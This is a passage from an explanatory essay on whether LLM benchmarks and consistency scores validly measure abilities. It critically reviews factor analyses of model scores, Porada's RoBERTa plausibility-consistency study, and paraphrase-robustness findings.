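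### Whether tests can tell abilities apart

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran convergent and discriminant checks on 56 benchmarks using 53 models. They labelled each benchmark with the concept it was meant to measure, such as reasoning or knowledge, and compared how the benchmarks ranked the models. Benchmarks for the same capability often agreed no better than benchmarks for different ones. In some cases, sharing a format mattered more to agreement than sharing a concept. One benchmark's accuracy score, meant to measure social bias, ranked models more like the reasoning benchmarks than like the other bias benchmarks.

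A strong correlation between a consistency score and a reasoning benchmark would not show that the score measures reasoning, since the score might correlate just as strongly with a test of general knowledge. A weak correlation is ambiguous too. Desai and colleagues point out that two sound benchmarks may disagree because their designers meant different things by the same word.

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, tried to find the separate abilities behind such scores. Kearns analysed the results of 4,395 open models on 19 tasks, which included detecting sarcasm and tracking shuffled objects. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64. In a factor analysis, which explains many scores by a few hidden quantities called factors, one factor accounted for 72 per cent of the variation that the tasks shared.

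Kearns argues that such a factor, which psychologists might take for general intelligence, is largely a proxy for a model's number of parameters. When Kearns controlled for size, the average correlation between tasks fell to 0.48. This partly supports the argument, but 0.48 is still substantial, and size accounted for slightly less than half of the variation in the factor. The rest could reflect better training data or a general ability.

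Kearns then built a model in which size influences abilities, and abilities raise scores along an S-shaped curve. The dominant factor disappeared, and the three largest factors explained 41, 36 and 14 per cent of the shared variation. Kearns concludes that including size shows the dominant factor to be illusory. But the change seems to come from the shape of the curve, because a version with an S-shaped curve and no information about size gave nearly the same split, at 41, 37 and 14 per cent.

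The new method also predicted scores on a task left out of the analysis with a smaller average error than an earlier method (1.16 against 1.47). The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.64), and about 70 per cent of it came from one task. Kearns's study does not yet provide a reliable measure of any ability, but it does offer a practical way to test claims about consistency, by checking whether the correlations behind them hold among models of similar size.

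### A case from tests of coreference

Two expressions corefer if they refer to the same thing, as "Robert" and "he" do in "Robert woke up before he went to school". Researchers have long used coreference to test how well programs understand language. Porada (2025), in *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding*, shows that these tests have validity problems. Their designers define coreference differently, disagreeing for instance about whether "he" and "a doctor" corefer in "He is a doctor". Language models that did very well on specially written pronoun puzzles did worse than specialised programs on some pronouns in ordinary text.

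Porada then tested whether models can judge if an event is plausible, a narrower ability that resolving pronouns often requires. The main model was RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, trained further on about 3.3 million simple events from Wikipedia to tell them from randomly altered ones. After this training, it could rate a person breathing as plausible but a dentist breathing as implausible.

To measure such inconsistency, Porada replaced the words in an event with more and more general ones. Plausibility should rise to a single peak and then fall as "penguin flies" becomes "bird flies" and then "animal flies". But 52 per cent of RoBERTa's estimates on one dataset, and 51 per cent on another, were either higher than both of their neighbours or lower than both. Random estimates would give 67 per cent.

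The measure did not track how well the models matched people's judgements. A crude program that counted word pairs scored 50 per cent on it for both datasets, slightly better than RoBERTa. But when given one plausible and one implausible event, the program ranked them correctly 51 or 52 per cent of the time, barely above chance, compared with 64 and 67 per cent for RoBERTa.

Porada also built a version that rated each event as highly as the most plausible of its more general forms. This version had no stray peaks, and its rankings improved to 67 and 74 per cent, which is some evidence that inconsistency had been making the rankings worse. But this version can never rate a penguin flying as less plausible than a bird flying, so it is consistent partly because it cannot represent exceptions.

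Porada concludes that language models "lack a key component of robust, human-like understanding". The experiment supports only the narrower claim that plausibility estimates from RoBERTa and a few related models were inconsistent. Porada first published it in 2021, and it included none of the large models that the conclusion covers. Later work that Porada cites found that larger models such as GPT-3.5 may sometimes match people's judgements on the same datasets better than people match one another. That work concerns accuracy, so it doesn't show how consistent those models were.

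Factors other than understanding can also affect the score. The model learned from events mentioned in Wikipedia, and people seldom write that anyone breathes. A separate program chose the meaning of each word, and for a dog cooking a turkey it took "dog" to mean a contemptible person. Porada expected people to be consistent on these sequences but did not test whether they were.

### When prediction is enough

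Many testers can avoid these difficulties by making no claim about understanding. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of an employer who tests job applicants by having them manipulate blocks. The employer wants the scores to predict good work, and doesn't care about blocks or about which trait the test measures.

Anyone who plans to build a product on a language model can use consistency scores without a theory of understanding. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports that models gave the same answer to every paraphrase of a question for about 70 to 85 per cent of questions on average. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) found that paraphrasing changed whether the answer was correct for up to 23 per cent of questions. *Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026) uses consistency to judge individual answers, treating agreement across different contexts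 as a sign of how far to believe each one.

Success on at least one paraphrase does not demonstrate that a model can answer the question, although *Same Question, Different Answers* treats it that way. A model that guessed among four options each time would get at least one of five paraphrases right 76 per cent of the time.

Someone who uses a consistency score only for prediction still needs evidence that it predicts what they care about. They can't assume that higher consistency predicts better performance, since Mancoridis and Hitzig found that more consistent models repeated more medical mistakes. The evidence must also come from the setting where people will use the model. A hospital could compare a model's consistency on past cases with the diagnoses that doctors later confirmed, to learn how far to rely on consistency for similar patients.

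Cronbach and Meehl object to stopping at prediction because people often need forecasts about situations for which nobody has measured a correlation. A counsellor who knows only that a test predicts sweaty palms cannot say how a client will cope with a new job, but one who knows that it measures anxiety can make a reasonable guess. Users of general-purpose models often need such forecasts too, because they keep finding new things to ask. A justified claim that a model understands a concept would help them more than any list of past correlations. But it would help only if the skills that go together in people also go together in models, which Queloz and Beckmann doubt. Until someone shows that they do, it is more useful to tell users that the model changed its verdict on one haiku in ten when a single word changed.
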